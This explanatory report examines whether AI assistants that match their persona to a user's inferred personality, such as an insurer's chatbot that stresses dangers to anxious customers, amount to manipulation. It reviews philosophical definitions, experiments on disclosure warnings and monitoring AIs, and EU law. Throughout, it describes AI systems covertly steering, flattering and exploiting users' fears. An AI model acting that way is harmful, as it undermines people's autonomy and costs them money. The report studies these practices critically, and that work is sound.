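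One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the insurer would keep using a manner that no longer showed customers any reason to buy. It would keep an alarmed manner, because its only aim there is sales. The alarmed manner is therefore manipulation whether or not the insurer tells customers about it. The insurer would drop an undisclosed calm manner if it no longer helped customers understand their policies better, so the calm manner is not manipulation.

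The definition covers a lot of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. But a regulator could not simply ban everything he calls manipulation, and would need another test to pick out the harmful cases.

### Incentives, harm and the quality of the decision

AI researchers have tried to make these ideas measurable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks at four features. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour looks like planning towards some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence. One way to judge harm is to ask whether people would have been better off without the influence.

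An assistant trained on sales could show all four in the silent alarm version. If the insurer wrote the alarm into a prompt, the incentive and the intent would be the insurer's. The assistant's statements are true, but people can be manipulated with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real plane crashes to keep you from boarding a flight.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires secrecy. If people know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it, it is persuasion, and if they know but don't agree, it is coercion. These definitions make it hard to classify an insurance chatbot that tells a customer it is using alarm to influence her. She may dislike the alarm but stay because she needs an answer about hospital bills, which is hardly meaningful agreement. But Carroll and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving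 someone only one acceptable option, and she can close the chat and buy insurance elsewhere.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines a model's text as manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to worsen their decision-making. The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, so alarming a user can still count as manipulation even when the user is told about it.

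They also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Suppose the frightened customer buys the expensive policy and later needs one of the extras. The outcome is good for her, but the assistant still interfered with her judgement. Another customer who calmly chose the basic policy might later need the extras, although nobody manipulated her.

El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. They say that arguing in terms the listener cannot understand is not rational persuasion, which suggests that a company might even have a duty to take a calmer tone with an anxious customer, without announcing it. But they also warn that a model could identify highly neurotic people and target them with frightening messages. The warning is hypothetical, and the phone advertisement that GPT-3.5 wrote for neurotic readers showed no sign of working especially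 well on them.

The table shows how each account would judge the four versions.

| Account | Chosen calm | Silent calm | Silent alarm | Announced alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, if it only helps her think | Yes | No, if she understands the announcement |
| Worse reasoning (Noggle's 1996 account) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the fear still distorts her choice |
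| Indifference (Klenk) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four features (Carroll and colleagues) | No | Hidden but harmless | Yes, if it harms her | No, but hard to classify |
| Exploited biases (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it still worsens her decision |

The announcement improves her position, because she can now leave or ignore the alarm. But if she stays frightened, the insurer is still using her anxiety to sell her something she has no good reason to buy. Klenk seems right that admitting this does not make it honest persuasion.

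The accounts also differ on whether alarming customers is manipulation when nobody planned it. An insurer might let software try several manners and keep whichever sells best, which may be an alarming one. Susser and colleagues require intention, so it is unclear whether they would call this manipulation. Klenk's definition clearly covers it, because the insurer ignored whether the manner showed customers any reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects. An insurer that chooses manners by sales alone can foresee that some will sell by frightening people.

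### The autonomy argument

Susser and colleagues object to manipulation mainly because it undermines autonomy, the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. An autonomous person can think through her options and could, on reflection, endorse her reasons as her own. Applied to silent alarm, the argument runs:

1. The customer cannot see the insurer's profile of her.
2. She cannot compare the persona she meets with the ones other customers meet.
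3. She may therefore take the assistant's manner for a stable character that is the same for everyone.
4. If so, she cannot recognise how the manner affects her decision, or allow for it.
5. A decision is autonomous only if the person could recognise such influences and endorse her reasons on reflection.
6. Her decision to buy is therefore not fully autonomous.

A hidden profile is not enough to make adaptation manipulative. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers et al., 2021) argues that microtargeting can undermine autonomy when people don't know what a platform can infer about them or how it uses those inferences. But doctors also form impressions that their patients never see, and a profile that nobody used would not affect any decision. Nor is it enough that users can't compare what they are told with what others are told, since most conversations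 with salespeople are also private.

The mistake of assuming that the assistant has a stable character matters more. A customer can discount a travel agent's worry if the agent worries about everything, but if the agent is normally calm, the worry gives her some reason to think the trip is risky. The alarming assistant sounds worried because the customer is anxious. She may take its tone as evidence that Thailand is dangerous, when it only reflects the insurer's opinion of her. Whether users make this mistake needs testing, since those who know that assistants adapt may not make it.

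But she could make the same mistake about silent calm, which also relies on a hidden profile and a persona she can't compare with others. Few people would say that a considerate nurse undermines a patient's autonomy by speaking gently without explaining why. The argument also needs the premise that the insurer chose the manner because it sells, whether or not it helps her see good reasons. Most of the argument's force comes from this premise, and with it the argument is strong against silent alarm but weak against silent calm.

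Susser and colleagues would say that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand their own choices. This objection would apply to an assistant that calms a user without saying so only if the assistant exploited a weakness.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app that helps users question social expectations and live by their own goals. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and fully endorses these changes. They think the app has manipulated her even though she is autonomous. The example is not very convincing, because an app that openly encourages her to reflect may not be manipulating her.

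Their more useful, practical conclusion is that researchers who say a technology reduces autonomy should show it with evidence. An insurer could tell customers after they buy how the assistant chose its manner, and offer them a full refund. If many more cancelled when the assistant had been alarming without disclosing why than when it had been calm without disclosing why, that would suggest that they didn't endorse their reasons for buying. A low cancellation rate would be harder to interpret, since some customers might keep the policy because they were still frightened.

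### Salespeople, teachers and neutral manners

Defenders of adaptive assistants can point out that people adapt to each other all the time, usually without announcing it. A teacher slows down for a confused pupil, and a salesperson chats more with a talkative customer.

The teacher's behaviour is like silent calm, which most accounts allow. A salesperson who noticed a customer's fear and played on it would be manipulating her too, so the comparison does not excuse silent alarm. An assistant also differs from a salesperson. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a model can adjust its strategy throughout a long conversation, and that people can't review the vast number of conversations it has. Customers expect a salesperson to want a sale, but they may think something called an assistant is on their side.

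Another defence is that no manner is neutral, so whichever one the insurer chooses will influence somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with a story about a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival candidate out of the door. The insurer can still choose how it influences people. It could test which manner helps customers to answer questions about their policy correctly, and use that one. Whenever it mentions the price of an emergency flight, it could also say how often travellers need one.

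### Do small effects matter?

The experiments on matched messages and personas mostly found small effects or none, which may suggest there is little to worry about. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people in an experiment is easier than getting their attention and shifting their existing views.

This is a good reason to doubt predictions of irresistibly persuasive machines, but it is less reassuring about the insurer, because the customer has already come to the assistant with a question and probably has no firm views on travel insurance. A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. If alarming customers raises sales from 50 in 100 to 52, at least two people bought a policy because of it. Nor do the small effects found so far excuse the attempt, since on Klenk's account an insurer that tries to frighten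 customers into buying acts manipulatively even if it fails.

Some critics reply that small effects add up, as Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues argue about political microtargeting. Suppose silent alarm gets one extra customer in 200 to pay £60 for cover she doesn't need. Among a million customers, 5,000 would lose a total of £300,000. That would matter to a regulator, but frightening other customers as well doesn't make any one customer's decision less autonomous.

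To support this reply, researchers would need to measure purchases rather than ratings, and compare personalised manners with the single manner that works best overall. They would also need to show that the extra customers were worse off, because some people who buy more insurance need it.

Effects might also build up in one person over many chats. El-Sayed and colleagues worry about persuasion in steps too small to notice, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a system optimised over a long period has more opportunities to manipulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* compares this to social media, where one evening of scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but the habit can take up years.

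These arguments explain how effects could build up but don't establish that they do. Suppose each chat with a companion app made a user one percentage point more likely to subscribe. If the effects added up, 20 chats would raise the likelihood by 20 points. If half of the accumulated effect wore off before each new chat, the total increase would never reach two points. In the month-long experiment with warm chatbots, people's extra enjoyment shrank while their attachment lasted, so some effects may last longer than others.

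To test for a build-up, researchers would have to assign people to matched or unmatched personas for months and record their decisions repeatedly.

### What users want from personalisation

Many people may want an assistant that adapts to them. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists efficiency and usefulness among the benefits of personalisation. A personalised model can understand what someone means with fewer instructions. The paper also lists autonomy, which manipulation threatens, as a benefit because users gain control over how the model behaves.

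The same article describes risks that remain even when users get what they ask for. They may come to rely on the model too much, or hear their own opinions repeated back. The model may also make assumptions about them based on the groups it puts them in. Even a calm manner that the customer chose herself could lead her to overlook an important exclusion.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. National or international rules would set limits that nobody could remove, the provider could add its own restrictions, and users could personalise the model within those bounds. In the insurance example, the law might forbid exploiting a customer's anxiety, the provider might require the assistant to mention important exclusions, and the customer could choose how calm it sounded.

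In one idea of personalisation, a model learns from the user's feedback on its answers. A purchase is poor feedback of this kind, because buying an insurance policy after an alarming chat does not mean that the user wanted to be alarmed. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite surveys in several countries in which people disapproved of opaque targeting based on sensitive characteristics, such as political views or sexual preferences. People who welcome an assistant that adapts to their requests can still object to its adapting to their weaknesses.

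## Tests of warnings and disclosure

The easiest remedy for an assistant that plays on people's weaknesses is to tell them when it does so. This protects them only if they can discount an influence they know about, as Susser and colleagues expect they can. The tests involving personality all used written advertisements. Researchers have since tested warnings with chatbots, but those warnings were mostly about persuasion in general.

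### A pop-up on tailored advertisements

Carrella and colleagues tested a warning in three studies, using real political advertisements from Facebook. Each participant rated fifteen advertisements, ten that suited their level of openness and five that did not. A pop-up warning covered a random five of the ten until the participant closed it. In the later two studies, the warning began "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

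The table shows how much more persuasive people found the targeted advertisements, on a five-point scale, and how far the pop-up lowered those ratings.

| Study | People | Advantage of targeting | Reduction from the pop-up | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 (not significant) | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 (not significant) | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 (p = 0.046) | 37% |

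Targeted advertisements kept most of their advantage, but Carrella and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the pop-up had no meaningful effect. They judged the studies by their ability to detect a 5% fall in the ratings of targeted advertisements. Those ratings averaged about 2.7 or 2.8, so a 5% fall is about 0.14 points, which is most of the advantage the pop-up was meant to remove. The studies would almost certainly have detected the loss of nearly all the advantage, but they could easily have missed the loss of a third. Roughly pooling the three results gives a reduction of 0.04 points, or about a quarter of the advantage.

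The studies included only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, so that it was clear which advertisements suited them. Targeting probably works less well on the 40% in the middle, and a warning might affect them differently.

In the last two studies, everyone also read an explanation of microtargeting before seeing any advertisements. If the explanation made people more sceptical of all fifteen advertisements, the comparison would not show it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may even have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

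Participants also knew that the targeting relied on their own answers to an earlier questionnaire, which they may have minded less than secret profiling. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, showed 348 people an advertisement for an online art gallery. Interest averaged 2.96 out of 7 with no explanation, 3.10 with a notice that the advertisement was based on information people had given about themselves, and 2.52 with a notice that it was based on information the advertiser had inferred.

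Disclosure can also help the seller. Kim and colleagues found that people on a loyalty scheme's website, which customers tend to trust, clicked on recommendations slightly more often when the heading explained that the recommendations were based on clicks on that site. A company free to write its own notice could choose wording that increases sales.

### Disclosure in the iPhone experiment

Matz and colleagues tested disclosure in the larger of their two iPhone experiments, in which people tended to prefer advertisements that matched their personality. The researchers randomly divided 471 people into three groups. They told the first group nothing about the source of the advertisements, the second that an AI had written them, and the third that an AI had written them and tailored them to different personalities. The matching effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

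The experiment was too small to show that disclosure makes no difference, because each group had only about 157 people. The matching effect for extraversion was 0.29 in the whole sample. Judging by its confidence interval, a difference in the effect between two groups would have been significant only if it was about 0.26 or more. If disclosure had halved the effect, the experiment would have missed that reduction about four times out of five.

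It was also an odd test of resistance, because participants compared two tailored advertisements and anyone who disliked tailoring had no untailored one to choose. Learning that one was aimed at outgoing people might even have helped extraverts pick it.

### Detecting is not resisting

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to help people recognise targeting for themselves instead of flagging each advertisement. They showed 284 women in the UK the ten beauty advertisements from the Facebook campaign and asked whether each one targeted people with their personality. Half the women had first completed a short extraversion questionnaire and learned how they compared with other people. This group was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the others, who had received feedback on how readily they take to technology.

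A second experiment, with 544 women, tested parts of this training. Women who answered the extraversion questionnaire without getting feedback were right 83% of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, about the same as women who read about an unrelated trait (70%). A general explanation of how advertisers use personality would therefore probably not help people much in spotting ads that do this.

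The researchers did not measure whether the women who spotted the targeting wanted the make-up less. An introvert may recognise that the slogan "Beauty isn't always about being on show" is meant for her and like it more for that reason. The researchers had also told the women to look for targeting, which most customers don't do.

A shopping experiment shows how much detecting persuasion can differ from resisting it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when an ordinary search page listed those books first, and 61.2% of the time when a chatbot actively promoted them.

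Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those. They identified the promoted books with 35.1% accuracy, about twice the 17.9% in the group without a warning. Yet 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than in the group without a warning. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, so the comparison is not strictly randomized.

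### Warnings before a conversation

Telling people they are talking to an AI has almost no effect on persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone knew it was a chatbot anyway. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages.

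A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which revealed its position, its method and the requirement to hide its aim. The shift in this group was only 6.3 points. These participants also found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing against it more in their minds.

A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people before a chat that language models can have motives besides accuracy and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

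It is not clear why warnings worked so much better in politics than in the bookshop. People usually have a political opinion to fall back on when they distrust an argument. The shoppers may not have had a favourite book in mind, and a sponsored book can still be good. The travel insurer's customer is more like the shoppers.

The evidence on warnings about a chatbot's manner is less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. Some saw a label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The label lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A persona matched to the user is more like flattery than like a political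 argument, so a notice about an assistant's tone might also fail to reduce the assistant's influence.

### A second AI that warns the user

A warning can also come during the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI that read each chat and sent the user private advice when it flagged possible manipulation. The second AI could not block or change the assistant's messages. The 120 participants each made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of them, the assistant secretly favoured a particular option.

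People chose that option 65.4% of the time without the second AI and 30.4% of the time with it. The reduction was largest for investments (45 points) and smallest for hiring (19 points), where it was not significant. Everyone had an assistant, so some of the 65.4% might have chosen the same option without one, but this doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without the second AI.

When the assistant was honest, however, people with the second AI made the appropriate choice 8.6 points less often. The second AI sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. Similarly, an insurance customer might get a warning when the assistant mentions an exclusion she needs to know about.

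In one of the two manipulative conversations, the assistant also had the person's Big Five scores and details of their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This did not make it significantly more successful. The estimates ranged from 19 points less successful in hiring to 20 points more successful in a business decision, and averaged about one point. But each decision had only about 30 manipulative conversations with the profile and 30 without, so even a difference of 20 points could be due to chance. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect of personalisation.

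*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from pointing out manipulative tactics during the chat. People who saw these notices moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 15.3 for people who did not. Such a system might flag an assistant that keeps returning to the price of an emergency flight. But it has access to only one conversation, so it couldn't detect that calmer customers were hearing less about the flight.

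### What a notice would have to say, and when

The insurer's imaginary announcement might read: "This assistant is trying to sell you insurance. It has guessed from your messages that you are anxious. It is stressing the dangers because anxious customers spend more." The evidence that warnings work is strongest for the first sentence, since warnings about an intention to persuade halved the effect of political chatbots. The art gallery experiment's result for inferred information gives some support to the second. Nobody has tested a notice like the third, which tells users that a persona was chosen to suit their personality.

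The notice should also cover any facts about the user that the assistant builds into its arguments. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people moved further towards an AI's recommendation about stocks when it argued from their own circumstances, but did not rate the AI any more highly. Matching their conversational style had no effect, so a notice that mentioned only tone would have left out the tactic that influenced them.

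The first sentence can appear before the chat begins. The second has to appear when the assistant's manner changes and before the customer chooses a policy, because the assistant has nothing to base a guess on until it has read some of the chat. Disclosure after the sale probably comes too late for most people. The book shoppers could take a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books.

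A notice that states the assistant's guess about a customer's personality would often be wrong, because guesses from an ordinary chat are barely better than chance. Wrong guesses would puzzle or offend some customers, and a customer who really is anxious might also dislike reading the notice.

People may also overlook the notice or get used to it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, 49% did not notice the advertising in a chatbot's replies even with a disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their notice may weaken with repetition, and that a company could misreport its aims.

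### A notice, a switch, a profile or a ban

An off switch would let users keep the assistant but stop it adapting to their personality. The experiments described here did not test whether offering one makes people harder to persuade. The switch would protect only those who used it, and an anxious customer with a question about hospital bills is unlikely to look through the settings first.

Letting users see what the assistant has inferred about them would give them more evidence for judging its answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display of a model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class. The 19 people who tried it could change a guess and get a new answer. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his social class to low, and got an eight-day itinerary. A similar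 display for personality would let the insurance customer set her anxiety to low and see whether the flight still came up. This would give her a comparison with other customers, which she otherwise lacks.

People seem to like such displays. Chen and colleagues' participants wanted to keep using theirs, although five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past chats. The users were more curious than upset, but they were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. Neither study measured whether seeing the profile made people harder to persuade.

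A default ban would forbid companies from matching an assistant's persona to a user's inferred personality unless the user asked for it. It would protect people who never read notices or open menus. The experiments that compare matched with unmatched messages and personas indirectly test such a ban, because they show the effects users would avoid if every company obeyed it.

| Design | What the user has to do | What researchers have tested |
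|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read it and discount the influence | Effects on persuasion, but not for a persona matched to personality |
| Off switch | Find it and use it | No effects on persuasion |
| View of inferred profile | Open it and understand it | Reactions in two small studies, but no effects on persuasion |
| Default ban | Nothing | Effects of matching itself, but not of a ban |

A ban on matching an assistant's persona to the user might remove less influence than a good warning. In the largest political experiments, banning personalisation would have removed less than half a point of opinion change, while a warning as effective as Orchinik and Rand's would have removed about four points. A ban would also still let the insurer use the alarming manner on everybody. But if a matched persona works very well on a few people, those people may be the least able to discount it after a warning.

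Testing whether a notice weakens the effect of matched personas would take a large experiment. Suppose that matching raised the share of customers who buy from 50% to 55% and that a notice halved this gain. Researchers would need four groups, with and without matching and with and without the notice. They would need about 12,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the notice's effect on the gain.

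## Legal rules and provider policies

The main AI and consumer laws in the EU and the United States don't mention matching a persona to a user's personality, so whether silent alarm is legal depends on general rules about manipulation, unfair selling and personal data. In the silent alarm version of the insurance example, the assistant guesses that a customer is anxious and keeps mentioning the price of an emergency flight so that she buys the more expensive of two policies. The price is accurate, but both policies cover the flight. Older rules about selling fit this case better than the new rules about AI.

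### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Point (a) applies only when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* quotes an official as saying that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

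The technique is the easiest element to establish. The European Commission's definition covers techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. One of its examples is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which is close to what the insurer does. The ban also covers influences that people notice but can't resist, so announcing the alarm would not necessarily make it legal.

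The rules can apply even if nobody planned the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. An insurer whose software kept whichever manner sold best would have difficulty arguing that the alarm it caused was incidental.

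It is harder to show that the alarm materially distorts behaviour. The alarm must appreciably impair customers' ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. For the European Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect one's behaviour, and the alarmed customer lacks that understanding. But the Commission also requires more than a minor influence, normally judged by its effect on the average member of the targeted group. If alarm raises sales of the expensive policy from 50 to 52 per 100 anxious customers, the insurer can argue that the average anxious customer makes the same decision either way. However, authorities may look at particular individuals when manipulation is personalised, and they need to show only that the distortion was likely.

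The case probably fails the requirement of significant harm. Financial loss can qualify, and the European Commission would consider how severe, widespread and reversible it was. The Commission also says the effect on each individual must be material. Paying €60 for unnecessary extras is unlikely to be a significant loss for most people, even if thousands of customers do it. The same technique could break the law if it sold someone an investment that cost them their savings. BusinessWorld lists manipulating users into "substantial financial commitments" among the prohibited practices.

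### Is an anxious temperament a protected vulnerability?

Point (b) of Article 5 prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The prohibition does not require a manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

An anxious temperament does not by itself place someone in any of the listed groups. The European Commission counts emotional vulnerabilities only if they result from belonging to one of these groups. It excludes loneliness from the social and economic category because anyone can be lonely, and the same reasoning would exclude ordinary anxiety. A severe and lasting anxiety disorder might count as a disability, since the term includes long-term mental impairments that hinder people's participation in society. But a high neuroticism score is not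 a diagnosis, and most people who have one do not have such a disorder.

The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance policies, among other things, which may lead to significant loss of savings. An assistant that frightened confused 80-year-old customers into buying cover might therefore break point (b), but it could do the same to anxious 40-year-olds without breaking that point. The Commission says that exploiting other groups' weaknesses may still fall under point (a), though this helps the anxious customers only if the harm to them is significant.

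According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, both prohibitions ultimately aim to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Silent alarm undermines that ability even when the customer loses little money, so the harm requirement keeps the prohibitions from fully achieving their aim.

Amendments in July 2026 did not change this. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments added two prohibitions to Article 5, effective from 2 December, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material.

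### Disclosure and profiling

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The insurer could meet this duty with a label that didn't mention the customer's anxiety. In experiments, such labels have had almost no effect on persuasion.

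Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when they are using emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition doesn't cover guessing from a customer's typed messages that she is anxious, but it would probably cover a telephone assistant that judged her emotions from her voice.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful because it covers the guess itself. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. A company that profiles customers needs a legal basis, must tell them why it uses their data and treat them fairly. If the insurer relied on its "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, it would have to weigh them against the customer's interests, and it would struggle to justify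 secretly using her fear to sell her something. If it recorded that she had an anxiety disorder, it would probably need her explicit consent, because that is health data.

The customer can also ask for a copy of her data and object to profiling for direct marketing. These rights are of little use if she doesn't suspect manipulation. Even if she does, a language model can adapt its tone to her anxiety without storing an anxiety score, so her request might produce only the chat transcript.

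The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a tone of voice probably isn't such a decision. But European data protection authorities have said in their guidelines on profiling that targeted advertising can have such effects, depending partly on whether the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities.

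The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. Those changes were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act became law in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Unfair selling

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, applies to any business that sells to consumers in the EU. The European Commission points out that the directive doesn't require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the practice actually changed anyone's decision.

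The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information may mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decision. The assistant stresses the flight whenever it recommends the expensive policy, which implies that the basic policy doesn't cover the flight. A regulator could call that misleading without knowing anything about personality.

The directive also bans aggressive practices, including harassment and undue influence. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Fear of a hospital bill abroad might not be serious enough. A separate blacklist bans materially inaccurate claims about the danger to consumers or their families if they don't buy. The insurer's claims are accurate, so that ban doesn't cover them.

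Anxious customers may be harder to protect under the general test, which is normally based on an average consumer who is reasonably observant and careful. The directive makes an exception for clearly identifiable groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but it does not list anxiety. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about insurance sold alongside personal loans, the Court of Justice nevertheless accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. It did not decide that selling the two together was always unfair.

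The Insurance Distribution Directive also requires insurers to act honestly and in customers' best interests. Any policy they propose must be consistent with the customer's demands and needs, a duty that a company selling luggage does not have. This may be the simplest rule to enforce when an insurer knows that a customer has no use for a policy's extras, because a regulator can compare the policy with the customer's answers instead of assessing the assistant's tone.

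Since June 2026, another directive has also required national laws to prohibit sellers of financial services, including insurance, from manipulating customers through the design or operation of their websites and apps. It is unclear whether a chatbot's manner counts as part of that operation. When such a company uses a chatbot, customers can ask to deal with a human before they buy. This could help them, provided that the human doesn't get a script based on the profile the chatbot used.

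### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to replace the 2005 directive. The act would keep the existing rules on unfair practices and add new ones for dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It is not yet law, and Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council will now discuss it.

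Article 10 of the proposal is the most relevant to the insurer. It would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so that ban does not cover an insurer's own website.

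The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs. One of them, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. If the customer had chosen the basic policy and the assistant kept bringing up the flight, the insurer might break that rule regardless of her personality. The Commission could later add other designs without a new law, possibly including pressure based on an inferred trait.

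The articles on personalisation would do less. The table shows how they would apply.

| Article | What it would ban | Why silent alarm might escape |
|---|---|---|
| 12, personalised advertising | Targeting by profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data such as health data | An ordinary personality trait is not on the list of sensitive data, and a sales conversation may not count as targeted advertising |
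| 13, personalised prices | Harmful prices based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable | Everyone pays the same price for the same policy |

The requirement of reasonable certainty would favour companies that guess badly. A model that classifies an ordinary customer as more anxious than average is right only about 55% of the time, so an insurer using it could truthfully deny being certain about anyone while still profiting from the guesses on average. Article 12 also omits a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission had preferred in its impact assessment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

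The new definition of vulnerability may cover some anxious customers but not others. It keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or distress can make anyone vulnerable online, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them. A customer who has just had bad news from her doctor might meet the new definition, but one who has worried all her life probably would not, because a temperament is neither a misfortune nor a grave circumstance.

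The proposal could matter more for companion apps. Sibony and colleagues note that it would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a chatbot that made users feel guilty about saying goodbye could break the law without selling them anything. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding part of an EU legal text. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal would mostly require companies to let users turn off addictive features, which include certain AI interactions. The Commission rejected the stronger option of turning such features off by default, partly because it might disrupt business models.

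The Commission currently coordinates national consumer authorities but cannot enforce these rules itself. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that the new law would let the Commission investigate large cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Companies would have twelve months to comply after the law entered into force.

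### Deception and unfairness in the United States

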